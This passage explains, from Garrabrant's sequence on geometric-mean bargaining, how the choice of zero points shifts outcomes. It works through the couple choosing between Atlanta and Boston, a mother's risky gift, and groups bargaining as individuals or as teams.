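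The zero points matter just as much. Adding 0.4 to all of Bob's utilities doesn't change any of his preferences, but it makes Atlanta worth 0.600 to the couple and Boston 0.548, so they now choose Atlanta. In bargaining terms, Bob has more to lose if they fail to agree, so he has to concede more. Lowering one person's zero point therefore makes the rule favor that person less, although one might expect the opposite from a rule that is supposed to help the badly off.

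In the case of the mother with one gift, the choice of zero points greatly changes how much risk she accepts. If each child's utility is 1 with the gift and 0 without it, giving it to her son has a geometric mean of zero. She would therefore rather toss a coin to decide who gets it, even with a 99% chance that the gift is destroyed, than give it to him. If going without counts as 1 and getting the gift as 2, she accepts at most about a 17% risk of losing it. The children's own preferences between lotteries are the same in both cases, so those preferences don't determine which zero points she should use.

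If two people are free to part, a plausible zero point for each is what they would get without an agreement. With three people, the zero point is less clear, because two of them might make an agreement that leaves out the third. The parts of one person can't separate at all. Thompson sampling has a more natural zero point, which is no chance of acting on a given hypothesis, but this doesn't help when the parties are people or wishes with their own utilities.

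Zero points also make it hard to combine groups, because the result can depend on whether members bargain as individuals or as teams. Suppose two teams each rank options by the product of their members' utilities. Option X gives both teams a product of 4, and option Y gives the first team 5 and the second 3. If all the members bargain together, they choose X, because the product of all their utilities is 16 for X and 15 for Y. Now suppose the teams bargain as units, and without an agreement the first would get 3 and the second nothing. Multiplying the teams' gains over those amounts gives 1 × 4 = 4 for X and 2 × 3 = 6 for Y, so they choose Y.

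Garrabrant ends the sequence by saying that he has no unified theory and asking where the zero points come from. Until someone answers that question, two people can accept his rule, agree on the weights and on everyone's preferences, and still disagree about whether the couple should live in Atlanta or Boston.
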